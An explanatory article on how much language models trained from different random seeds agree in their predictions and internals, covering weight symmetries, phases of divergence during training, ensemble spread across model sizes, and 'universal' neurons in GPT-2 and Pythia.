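# How far language models trained from different random seeds share internal features

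## What a random seed changes and what two models could share

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. Developers start training from random weights. If they train the same architecture on the same data from two different random starts, the two models reach nearly the same loss with weights that look unrelated. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside such models, mostly studies one trained copy at a time. How far its findings apply to other copies depends on how much of the internal machinery training reproduces from a different random start.

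### What the seed sets

A seed is the number from which a computer's random number generator starts. The same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers, so a researcher who records it can repeat the draw. A *model seed* fixes a language model's starting weights and, in most studies, the order of its training data. (Sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features in a trained model, also start from random weights and have a seed of their own.)

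The starting weights are small random numbers. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) drew them from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, with the extreme values cut off. The seed can also change more than the order of the training data. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) note that their training software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. Different seeds therefore produce different sequences from the same corpus, with different documents next to each other.

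Two runs with the same seed can also diverge. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the sum of three numbers can depend on which two the machine adds first. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and unless the software forces a fixed order, the order can vary from run to run. The resulting differences are tiny, but each training step builds on the one before, so they can grow over hundreds of thousands of steps. The public sets of retrained models do not isolate this effect, so a measured difference between two seeds includes any difference caused by the hardware.

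### The parts that researchers compare

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*, which has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 model. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back, so the final vector accumulates the outputs of all the layers.

A layer has two parts. The first is a set of *attention heads*, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. For every token a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, its *attention pattern*, which determines how much it takes from each. The second part is a feed-forward or MLP block, which works on one token at a time. Given a normalised vector x, it computes

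MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Each entry of the hidden layer in the middle is a *neuron*. Row j of W₁ determines which inputs activate neuron j, and column j of W₂ determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active.

Heads and neurons can be identified by their weights, but *features* are harder to identify. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the model's activations. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed one way this can happen in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then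 recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from most inputs, it stored extra features as overlapping directions, which caused some interference between them. Storing more features than there are neurons is called *superposition*. Two networks could hold the same features but spread them over their neurons in different ways, so a neuron with no counterpart in the second model is weak evidence that the second model lacks the features that neuron responds to.

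### Why the weights cannot be compared entry by entry

Subtracting one set of weights from the other fails as a way to compare two models, and a network with three neurons is enough to show why. Its input is a single number, its neurons have no offsets, and σ denotes the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A: input weight, output weight | 1, 4 | −2, 1 | 3, −1 |
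| Network B: input weight, output weight | 3, −1 | 1, 4 | −2, 1 |

For an input of 2, the neurons of network A take the values 2, 0 and 6, and the output is 4×2 + 1×0 − 1×6 = 2. In network B the same values appear in the order 6, 2, 0, and the output is again 2. The outputs agree for every input because B is A with its neurons listed in another order, but no weight in B equals the weight in the same position in A. Averaging the weights in each position gives input weights 2, −0.5 and 0.5 and output weights 1.5, 2.5 and 0. For an input of 2, the averaged network returns 6 instead of 2.

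In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) write the general rule with a permutation matrix P, which reorders the entries of a vector. The rule replaces W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The output stays the same because σ treats every entry alike, so reordering before it has the same effect as reordering after it, and Pᵀ then undoes P. Three neurons can be ordered in six ways. Each MLP block in the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model has 4,096 neurons, which can be ordered in 4,096 factorial ways, and each of the model's 24 layers can be reordered separately. Nothing in training favours one order over another, so there is no reason to expect two seeds to produce the same one.

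Attention heads can also be reordered within a layer without changing its output, because the layer adds up the outputs of its heads and a sum does not depend on order. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that if the first head of layer 3 does a certain job in one model, there is no intrinsic reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to do it in a retrained copy.

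The residual stream allows even more freedom, because its axes can be rotated as well as reordered. Suppose we apply a rotation R to every token's vector x. We can replace each matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ, which gives the same output because WRᵀRx = Wx, and multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left. The model then computes exactly the same function in different coordinates. *ARO* (2026) makes explicit that this equivalence is exact only if all the matrices that read from or write to the stream are rotated together, across every layer.

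The normalisation that each layer first applies to the vector does not prevent this. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its overall size, and a rotation doesn't change that size. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, an operation that depends on the axes, but Theus and colleagues show how to move that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves RMSNorm.

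Neurons do not have this rotational freedom, because σ acts on each one separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Elhage and colleagues say that a layer of this kind has a *privileged basis*, meaning that its axes differ from other directions and it makes sense to ask what a single axis responds to.

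The residual stream's axes are not quite as arbitrary in practice as in theory. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates stand out in trained transformers, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its steps separately for each coordinate. This makes some axes unusual within one model, but it is no reason to expect axis 17 to carry the same information in two models, and a measurement on small models suggests that it does not. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) took nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model with a 512-entry residual stream, and found for each pair the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. If the axes already lined up, this rotation would be close to the identity matrix, which changes nothing. A random rotation has an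 expected distance from the identity of the square root of 2 × 512, or 32, and the fitted rotations matched this to within 0.1%, so the coordinates do not line up at all. This distance does not show that the two models have anything in common, since a rotation fitted between two unrelated sets of vectors would be about as far from the identity. Evidence of shared content has to come from how well the activations match after the rotation.

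Theus and colleagues tested how much of the difference between two sets of weights comes from these symmetries. They took independently trained GPT-2 models and reordered the neurons, matched up the heads and rotated the residual stream of one model before averaging it with the other. They measured the *barrier*, the largest amount by which the loss of a weighted average of two models exceeds the same weighted average of their losses. The three-neuron networks above have a barrier even though they compute the same function. Reordering alone often leaves a barrier between transformers, but with the wider set of symmetries the team found low-loss straight paths between the GPT-2 models. A good part of the apparent distance between the models therefore came from labelling. However, the result concerns loss, and a low barrier does not establish that each neuron or head in one model has a counterpart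 in the other.

Researchers comparing seeds avoid the labelling problem by comparing what components do on the same text. For neurons, they correlate activations and search the whole second model for the best match. Attention patterns are easier to compare because their rows and columns are the tokens of the prompt, which are the same for both models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) chose them for that reason in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. For the residual stream, researchers either fit a rotation or use a similarity score that ignores rotation, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA).

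### Four levels of agreement

Even with the labels out of the way, "the same" can mean several things. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four levels:

- *Functional*: the networks produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Two language models agree at this level if they predict the same next tokens.
- *Algorithmic*: they reach the outputs by the same steps. An example would be two transformers that learn to sort strings and both arrive at the same sorting procedure.
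- *Representational*: they hold the same information internally, for instance the position of each token in the text, wherever and however they store it.
- *Implementation*: individual components do the same specialised job. Induction heads are the best-known candidate. Such a head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

Two models can agree at one level and differ at another. They can give identical answers by different methods, and they can represent the same information without any matching neurons, as we would expect from superposition. A high score for predictions can therefore accompany a low score for neurons, and neither score can replace the other. Gurnee and colleagues add that agreement at any level is usually a matter of degree, ranging from exact equivalence to a shared general pattern.

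### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separately trained networks converge on the same internals is older than modern language models, and some earlier work called it convergent learning. Its current form comes from *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Christopher Olah and collaborators on networks that classify images. The last of the essay's three main claims, the *universality hypothesis*, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit here is a group of features and the weights that connect them.

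Olah's group had found curve detectors, units that respond to curves at a particular angle, in four image networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also found detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse texture in several networks. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also saw a gap in earlier studies that had found correlated neurons in different networks, because neurons can correlate even if they detect different features. For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector would correlate strongly because dogs have fur. A proper test would first establish what a feature is, then show that the same feature forms in many models, and finally show that the same weights connect it to other features. Few later studies fully meet that standard.

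According to the essay, if the hypothesis holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and consult it when they study a new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

The hypothesis covers changes of architecture, data and task. A change of seed is much smaller. Gurnee and colleagues treat it as the smallest possible change, which makes it the test most favourable to the hypothesis. A component that does not reappear when only the seed changes is unlikely to appear in a model of a different design.

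The first close tests used small networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can work out the whole mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on group operations, such as addition modulo 113. A network can do this addition by representing each number as an angle on a circle, with a frequency that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round. Networks trained from four seeds all solved the task almost perfectly, with a test loss below 0.0000004, but one used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, another used 11, 12 and 18, and the other two used four frequencies each. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong and colleagues, found that networks can also differ in method. Some add the angles as one adds hours on a clock face, while others use a different procedure, which the paper calls Pizza. Which method a network learns changes sharply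 with its width and the strength of its attention, which are design settings, not seeds. A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), describes both methods as versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, so whether two networks count as using the same method depends on how much detail the comparison includes. These results don't settle how far language models share features. In addition modulo 113, every frequency works equally well, so chance can determine which ones a network uses. Features of text differ greatly in how much they help prediction, so language models trained from different seeds should tend to learn the same ones, at least among the most useful. But a language model has far more possible features to learn, and nobody has a list of the correct ones to check against.

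### The model sets

Testing this question on language models requires several full training runs that differ only in seed, and each run takes a lot of computing. In Sellam and colleagues' set, each took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Most studies therefore use a few public sets of models. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) released replications of GPT-2 in two sizes. Sellam's team retrained BERT, an older kind of model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Van der Wal's team extended the Pythia models. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models to compare training corpora, with three seeds for each combination of corpus and size.

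| Set | Sizes (parameters) | Seeds | Saved checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 replications | 124M and 355M | 5 per size | 610 per run |
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base (12 layers) | 25 | final model for all, 28 more for each of 5 runs |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M | 10 per size | 154 per run |
| DataDecide | 14 sizes from 4M to 1B, on 25 corpora | 3 per size and corpus | more than 30,000 in all |

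In MultiBERTs, PolyPythias and DataDecide, the seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, so comparing two runs cannot separate their effects. Some runs also had training problems. Stanford CRFM had to change how its models compute attention because training kept crashing, and warned that many of the finished runs might still have "structural flaws". Among the ten 410M models of van der Wal and colleagues, seeds 3 and 4 had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A comparison that includes them mixes ordinary variation between seeds with the effects of training problems.

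DataDecide offers fewer finished models for comparing seeds than its size suggests. Magnusson and colleagues trained all three seeds to the end only at 1 billion parameters. At every smaller size, the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the planned computation, so the set can't be used to compare finished models from different seeds across sizes. Its 1-billion-parameter models are also the largest in the four sets. Madaan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from ten seeds in 2024, but they did not release the checkpoints, according to van der Wal and colleagues.

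## How far predictions agree across seeds

Predictions are the easiest thing to compare between two seeds. Models with the same tokenizer assign probabilities to the same list of tokens, so a researcher can compare those probabilities directly, without matching neurons or heads. Two models can have nearly equal loss and still make different predictions. The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and in an average over a corpus, better predictions in one place can offset worse ones elsewhere.

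### Measuring disagreement

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models read the same context and produce next-token distributions p and q, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) ln [p(s) / q(s)]

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. The value is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows when tokens that are likely under p are unlikely under q. The paper defines *convergence* as the negative of the expected KL divergence between two randomly drawn seeds, averaged over contexts, so a higher value means that the seeds are more alike.

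Suppose only two tokens are possible. If one seed gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the other gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the first seed gives 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. The gap in probability is four times as wide, but the divergence is about 18 times as large. Swapping the two models changes 0.37 to 0.51, but the order doesn't matter here because the expectation covers both.

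Earlier work mostly used correlations. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from five seeds and recorded its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, on a million tokens. After the first 1,000 steps, surprisals from any two runs correlated above 0.95. Some tokens are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, which raises the correlation by itself, so a high value doesn't show that two models give nearly identical predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues give the example of two models that predict from word frequency alone, one with a sharper distribution than the other. Their surprisals correlate almost perfectly although their probabilities differ. Conversely, the surprisals of two untrained models hardly correlate, even when both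 models are close to giving every token the same probability.

### Four phases of training

Fehlauer and colleagues applied their measure to the PolyPythias models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They took five of the ten seeds at each size, which makes ten pairs, and compared them on 4,662 tokens from the validation set of the Pile, the models' training corpus. The checkpoints double in step number from 1 to 512 and then from 1,000 to 128,000. The seeds moved together and apart in four phases:

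| Phase | Training steps | Text processed by the end of the phase | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | 34 million tokens | Nearly the same probability for every token |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | 540 million tokens | Each token's overall frequency, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | 4.2 billion tokens | Context starts to matter |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | 300 billion tokens | Context-based predictions gradually settle |

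The first three phases take up less than 1.5% of training. In the second, the seeds converge because a corpus has only one set of token frequencies, so models that learn them make the same predictions. The seeds diverge in the third phase, when the models start using context, because there are many ways to do so. The slow return to agreement begins at about the time induction heads form, but the timing does not establish that they cause it.

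Chang and colleagues had found much the same sequence with their correlations. Agreement between runs peaked when the models were predicting from token frequency, fell as they came to resemble a model that looks at the previous four tokens, and then rose for the rest of training. The two studies used different corpora and measures, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one corpus or measure.

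It may seem odd that seeds can move apart while the loss of each one falls steadily, as it did in these models. An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that "She poured the" continues with one of three words:

| | tea | milk | wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both seeds, early | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Seed A, later | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Seed B, later | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

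A model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the KL divergence from the true frequencies to its predictions. For both seeds, this excess falls from 0.46 to 0.12 nats, while the divergence between the seeds rises from 0 to 0.22 because their predictions improve differently. That divergence cannot keep rising as both models approach the true frequencies, since two models that matched those frequencies exactly would also match each other.

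### Where the seeds agree and where they do not

Model size affects the last phase most. Predictions from different seeds converged again faster in larger models, while those of the smallest models hardly did and ended about as far apart as they had started. The divergence at step 0 comes from random noise around a uniform distribution, whereas the final divergence comes from different uses of context, so similar values do not mean that the smallest models' final predictions were as unrelated as those of untrained networks.

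The average also combines very different results for different tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues grouped positions in the text by the token that actually came next. The seeds' predictions stayed close after the second phase when that token was frequent, but diverged sharply when it was rare, ending further apart than at initialisation. Seeds agreed more on function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, than on nouns, adjectives and verbs. In the 410M models, disagreement on all three kinds of noun examined ended about as high as at step 0, or higher. Agreement was better for verbs, especially base forms and simple past forms.

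Function words are also frequent, so these two results could reflect the same effect. In a regression that included both frequency and part of speech, frequency still played a clear role from about step 256. The seeds agreed strongly on tokens that the trained models predicted with near certainty, but agreement was similar for tokens with a surprisal of 1 bit and tokens with more than 8 bits. Divergence varied widely between single positions. It was 0.013 where the next token was "ptions", presumably the end of a word whose beginning left little choice, and 2.87 where the next token was "LEY".

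Broadly the same phases appeared on BLiMP, a test that pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and checks which the model gives the higher probability. The later two phases also appeared in MultiBERTs, but the first two could not be confirmed there because that set of models has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 20,000.

The evidence comes from a small sample of English text and from models with at most 410 million parameters. One of the five 410M runs, seed 3, had sudden jumps in loss, and it is in four of the ten pairs at that size. If it has any effect, it probably makes the 410M models look less alike than they otherwise would, so it is unlikely to have produced the size result. The early phases are harder to interpret because they overlap with learning-rate warm-up, when training gradually increases the size of its updates from near zero. Predictions may barely change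 before step 16 because the updates are so small. Warm-up cannot explain everything, since the three smallest models share a learning-rate schedule and still differ in how far their seeds converge.

### Disagreement in larger models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) extended the comparison to 9.7 billion parameters in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They pooled models trained from several seeds by averaging their log-probabilities for each token and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The *spread* is the average loss of the separate models minus the loss of the pool. It equals the average KL divergence from the pool to its members, so it is zero if all the seeds agree. No pool can have a lower expected loss than the true distribution, so the spread cannot exceed the part of the models' average loss that better predictions could remove.

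Four families of models trained from independent seeds gave the following spreads, in nats per byte of text, on web pages from August 2026. The Delphi models come from the Marin project, which trained models from three seeds at each of eleven sizes.

| Family | Smallest model in the fit | Largest model | Exponent γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M: 0.047 | 410M: 0.030 | 0.138 |
| DataDecide, C4 corpus | 76M: 0.034 | 1.28B: 0.021 | 0.162 |
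| DataDecide, Dolma corpus | 191M: 0.027 | 1.28B: 0.020 | 0.152 |
| Delphi | 447M: 0.031 | 9.7B: 0.016 | 0.200 |

The last column comes from fitting a power law in which the spread is proportional to N^−γ for a model with N parameters. Larger models agree more, but the gain is slow. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the size of a model reduces the spread by 13%, and halving the spread takes 32 times as many parameters. With Pythia's exponent, halving it takes about 150 times as many.

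Some of that gain could come from data instead of size. The Delphi models saw between 1.2 billion and 160 billion tokens, with more for the larger ones, and only the Pythia models all trained on the same amount. To check, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that predict one byte at a time. Longer training barely changed the spread after an early stage. The team also left out Pythia runs with unusually high loss, keeping six of ten at 14M and eight at 410M, which can make the seeds look more alike than they are.

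As models get larger, a growing share of the spread across seeds comes from harder tokens, those on which a fixed reference model is less certain. This fits the earlier finding about rare and content words. Loss also falls faster than the spread. By one estimate, which assumes a value for the lowest possible loss, the spread makes up 9% of the loss above that minimum in the smallest Delphi models and 14% in the largest.

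With the byte-level models, unlike the public sets, the effects of starting weights and data order can be measured separately. Seeds that differed in both had a spread only about 4% larger than seeds that differed in starting weights alone, so data order seems to add little once the starting weights differ. Data order alone can still make models diverge, as it did when several copies of one partly trained model continued training on the remaining data in different orders. Copies that shared the first half of training had a spread about 63% smaller than that of fully independent runs. According to the fitted curve, sharing just the first 0.5% of training removes about 8% of the spread, so a disproportionate part of the final disagreement comes from the first steps.

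### Equal scores and different answers

Even a difference of a few hundredths of a nat can change the answers to individual questions. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly may miss the same 20 questions, or each may miss 20 that the other gets right.

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, compared the predictions of BERT models of five sizes. They pretrained each size from ten seeds, then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a specific task) five times. One task was MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, but two models from different pretraining seeds gave different answers on 10.7% of the items at the smallest size and 10.1% at the largest.

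Some of this disagreement comes from randomness in fine-tuning rather than from the model seed. Two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model differed on 7.2% of items at the smallest size and 8.6% at the largest. Using a different model seed added 3.5 percentage points in the smallest models and 1.5 in the largest. As model size increased, the contribution from pretraining fell and the contribution from fine-tuning rose, so the total stayed nearly constant.

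The model seed affects predictions more on unusual test items. In MultiBERTs, Sellam and colleagues found that copies of the same pretrained model agreed on 93.6% of MNLI items, while copies from different model seeds agreed on 90.1%. They also used HANS, a test in which two sentences share many words. On the HANS items where the shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence follows from the other, agreement was 88.3% for the same model seed and 81.9% for different ones. Accuracy on these items varied by almost 20 percentage points across model seeds, although the ordinary test items had shown little sign of this variation.

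PolyPythias gives a cleaner comparison because its models were not fine-tuned before testing. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each seed's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If each model chooses each of four options equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two seeds give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Accuracy rose during much of this decline in agreement, and by the end of training it was similar for nearly all seeds at each model size.

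Average scores can also vary between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for eight seeds of models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on several benchmarks differed greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Scores on HellaSwag (a test of choosing a plausible ending) and perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure derived from the loss) were relatively stable.

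Behaviour learned after pretraining can also depend on the pretraining run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models with 1 billion parameters each and found that the requests a model refuses depend more on its pretraining run than on its data. Refusals had a correlation of 0.984 between models from the same run, 0.811 between models with different seeds, and 0.779 between models that differed in both seed and data.

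### From outputs to internals

A language model computes a final vector f(x) for the text x and has a vector g(y) for every token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about models of this form. If two of them give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then one fixed linear map turns the final vectors of one into those of the other. The theorem requires that the vectors span the whole space, a condition that models with tens of thousands of tokens easily meet.

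Models trained from different seeds never agree exactly in their predictions, and the paper proves that a small KL divergence does not guarantee a linear map between their final vectors, as exact agreement would. The proof starts from one model and builds a second by exchanging the vectors of different tokens. It then moves each input's final vector f(x) so that its angle to the new vector of the most likely token is the same as its old angle to that token's old vector. Both models now give every input the same most likely token, but the second most likely can differ, because each token has new neighbours. Lengthening all the token vectors concentrates the probability on the most likely token, so the KL divergence between the models shrinks towards zero. This does not change the final vectors, and no linear map connects those of one model to those of the other.

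This construction works only for models that are almost certain of every answer. Text usually allows several continuations, so a language model also has to get the second and third choices roughly right, which constrains its final vectors more tightly. Nielsen and colleagues found dissimilar final vectors in trained networks with similar accuracy, but those networks classified small images into ten categories. Finding out how often language models with similar predictions differ in this way requires measuring their internals.

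Even the exact version of the theorem covers only the last vector before the output. Two models could compute that vector with different attention heads and neurons.

Inferring from disagreement is safer, because two models that compute different probabilities from the same text must differ internally, but the disagreement doesn't show exactly how. When they disagree about a rare noun, one may lack a feature that the other has, or both may have the feature but give it different weight in the output. Either difference can produce the same probabilities, so researchers have to compare the models' internal components to tell which it is.

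## Single neurons that recur across seeds

Because the axes of an MLP layer are not arbitrary, researchers can look for matching neurons in two models one at a time, without fitting a rotation first. Gurnee and colleagues did this on a large scale with the replications of GPT-2 to find out how many neurons have a counterpart in the other seeds. They suspected that neurons with counterparts would be easier to interpret than the rest, because they would be more likely to respond to a single thing.

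### Matching neurons by their activations

The main experiment used five GPT-2 medium models (355 million parameters each), trained from different random seeds and labelled a to e. Each model has 98,304 neurons across 24 layers. The team ran 100 million tokens from the test set of the Pile through the models and compared neuron activations on every token except padding, line breaks and the marker that opens a sequence.

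For neuron i in model a and neuron j in another model, they computed the Pearson correlation

ρᵢⱼ = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (sᵢsⱼ)

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the two neurons' activations on the same token, μᵢ and μⱼ are their averages, and sᵢ and sⱼ are their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. It ignores scale, so a neuron that always activates twice as strongly as its counterpart still scores 1.

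Comparing model a with one other model takes about 9.7 billion correlations, one for every pair of neurons. Storing all the activations would be impractical, so the team kept running sums and calculated the correlations at the end. For each neuron in model a, they took the highest correlation with any neuron in any layer of model b, and did the same for models c, d and e.

The best match among nearly 100,000 candidates can be close even if no neuron in the other model has the same function. To account for this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations in the other model by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. Each entry of the result is a random mixture of that layer's neurons. If the neuron axes were no different from random directions, these mixtures would match neuron i about as well as the real neurons do.

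The *excess correlation* of neuron i is the difference between the two best matches, averaged over the other models:

ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

Here M is the set of other models, so |M| is 4. The first maximum covers the real neurons of model m, and the second covers the random mixtures, whose correlations carry a bar. The following numbers are invented:

| Invented example | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Average |
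|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match among real neurons | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Best match among random mixtures | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Difference | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The paper calls a neuron *universal* if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so this one qualifies with 0.57. A neuron whose best matches averaged 0.70 would not qualify if the random mixtures reached 0.25. The formula does not require a one-to-one pairing, so several neurons in model a can have the same best match in model b and all count as universal.

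### How many neurons match

In model a of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed the test for recurring across seeds. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which both have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons.

| Model | Neurons | Reported share above 0.5 | Number above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |
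| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,253 |

The paper gives the count only for GPT-2 medium; the other two follow from the shares. (The count and the share for GPT-2 medium do not quite agree, since 1,253 is 1.27% of 98,304.)

Neurons that have a close match in one seed usually have one in the others too. For each neuron in GPT-2 medium, the team compared its correlation with its best match in the most similar of the four models and in the least similar. The difference averaged 0.049 across all neurons and 0.105 among the universal neurons. Best matches also tended to lie at a similar depth, which suggests that layers specialise in much the same order in each run.

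Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the smaller GPT-2 scores so much higher because larger models may have fewer universal neurons. They cite Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that fewer neurons in larger models had good explanations in plain language. But they leave the question open, because settling it would require larger models trained from several seeds.

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium differ less in their number of universal neurons than in the share of their neurons that are universal. GPT-2 medium has wider layers and more of them, giving it 2.7 times as many neurons in total. If it had exactly as many universal neurons as GPT-2 small, its share would be about 1.6%. Most of the fall from GPT-2 small's 4.16% would therefore occur even if the number of universal neurons stayed roughly constant.

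Size does not easily explain why Pythia-160M has less than a third as many universal neurons as GPT-2 small, since the two models have the same number of layers and neurons. They differ in training corpus, position encoding, numerical precision, and the use of dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training and was used only for GPT-2. None of the experiments separates the effects of these differences. Gurnee and colleagues also found more neurons with similar weights within GPT-2 small than within the other two models. These near-copies could raise the count, since one good counterpart in another seed is enough for all of them to count as universal.

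Research on single models does not clearly support the size explanation either. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and other collaborators tested for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models used fewer neurons to represent each feature, which should make single neurons easier to match. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that larger models have more neurons that detect particular tokens, a type that often recurs across seeds. But they also have more dead neurons, which never activate and so cannot match anything. The share of universal neurons could therefore rise or fall with size, depending on which change is larger.

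### What the matching neurons respond to

The input to a universal neuron's nonlinear function σ is negative on most tokens and strongly positive on a few, so the neuron activates rarely. The distribution of this input has high *skew*, meaning a long tail on one side, and high *kurtosis*, meaning more extreme values than a bell curve has. A neuron that responds only when one specific feature is present should have this kind of distribution. Other neurons in the same layer usually have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as a bell curve does. They may be mixing many features, since a sum of many unrelated influences also tends towards a bell curve.

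Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training used weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so a neuron should keep them only if they reduce the loss enough to offset the penalty. Gurnee and colleagues take the large weights as a sign that universal neurons matter to the model's performance.

To find out what the neurons respond to, the team inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test takes a yes-or-no property of tokens, such as "contains a digit", and calculates how much of a neuron's variance the property accounts for:

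1 − [(1 − β)V₀ + βV₁] / V

V is the variance of the neuron's activation over all tokens, V₁ and V₀ are its variances over tokens with and without the property, and β is the share of tokens that have the property. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of tokens contain a digit and that V = 1, V₀ = 0.2 and V₁ = 2. The score is then 1 − (0.198 + 0.02), or about 0.78, so whether a token contains a digit explains about 78% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

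The team sorted neurons into families by what activates them:

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Letter | A single letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it | As above (a type of single-token neuron) |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as whether it contains a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
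| Position | How far into the text the token stands | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular part of the network |
| Context | A topic or type of text, such as medical abstracts or places in Japan | Not specified |

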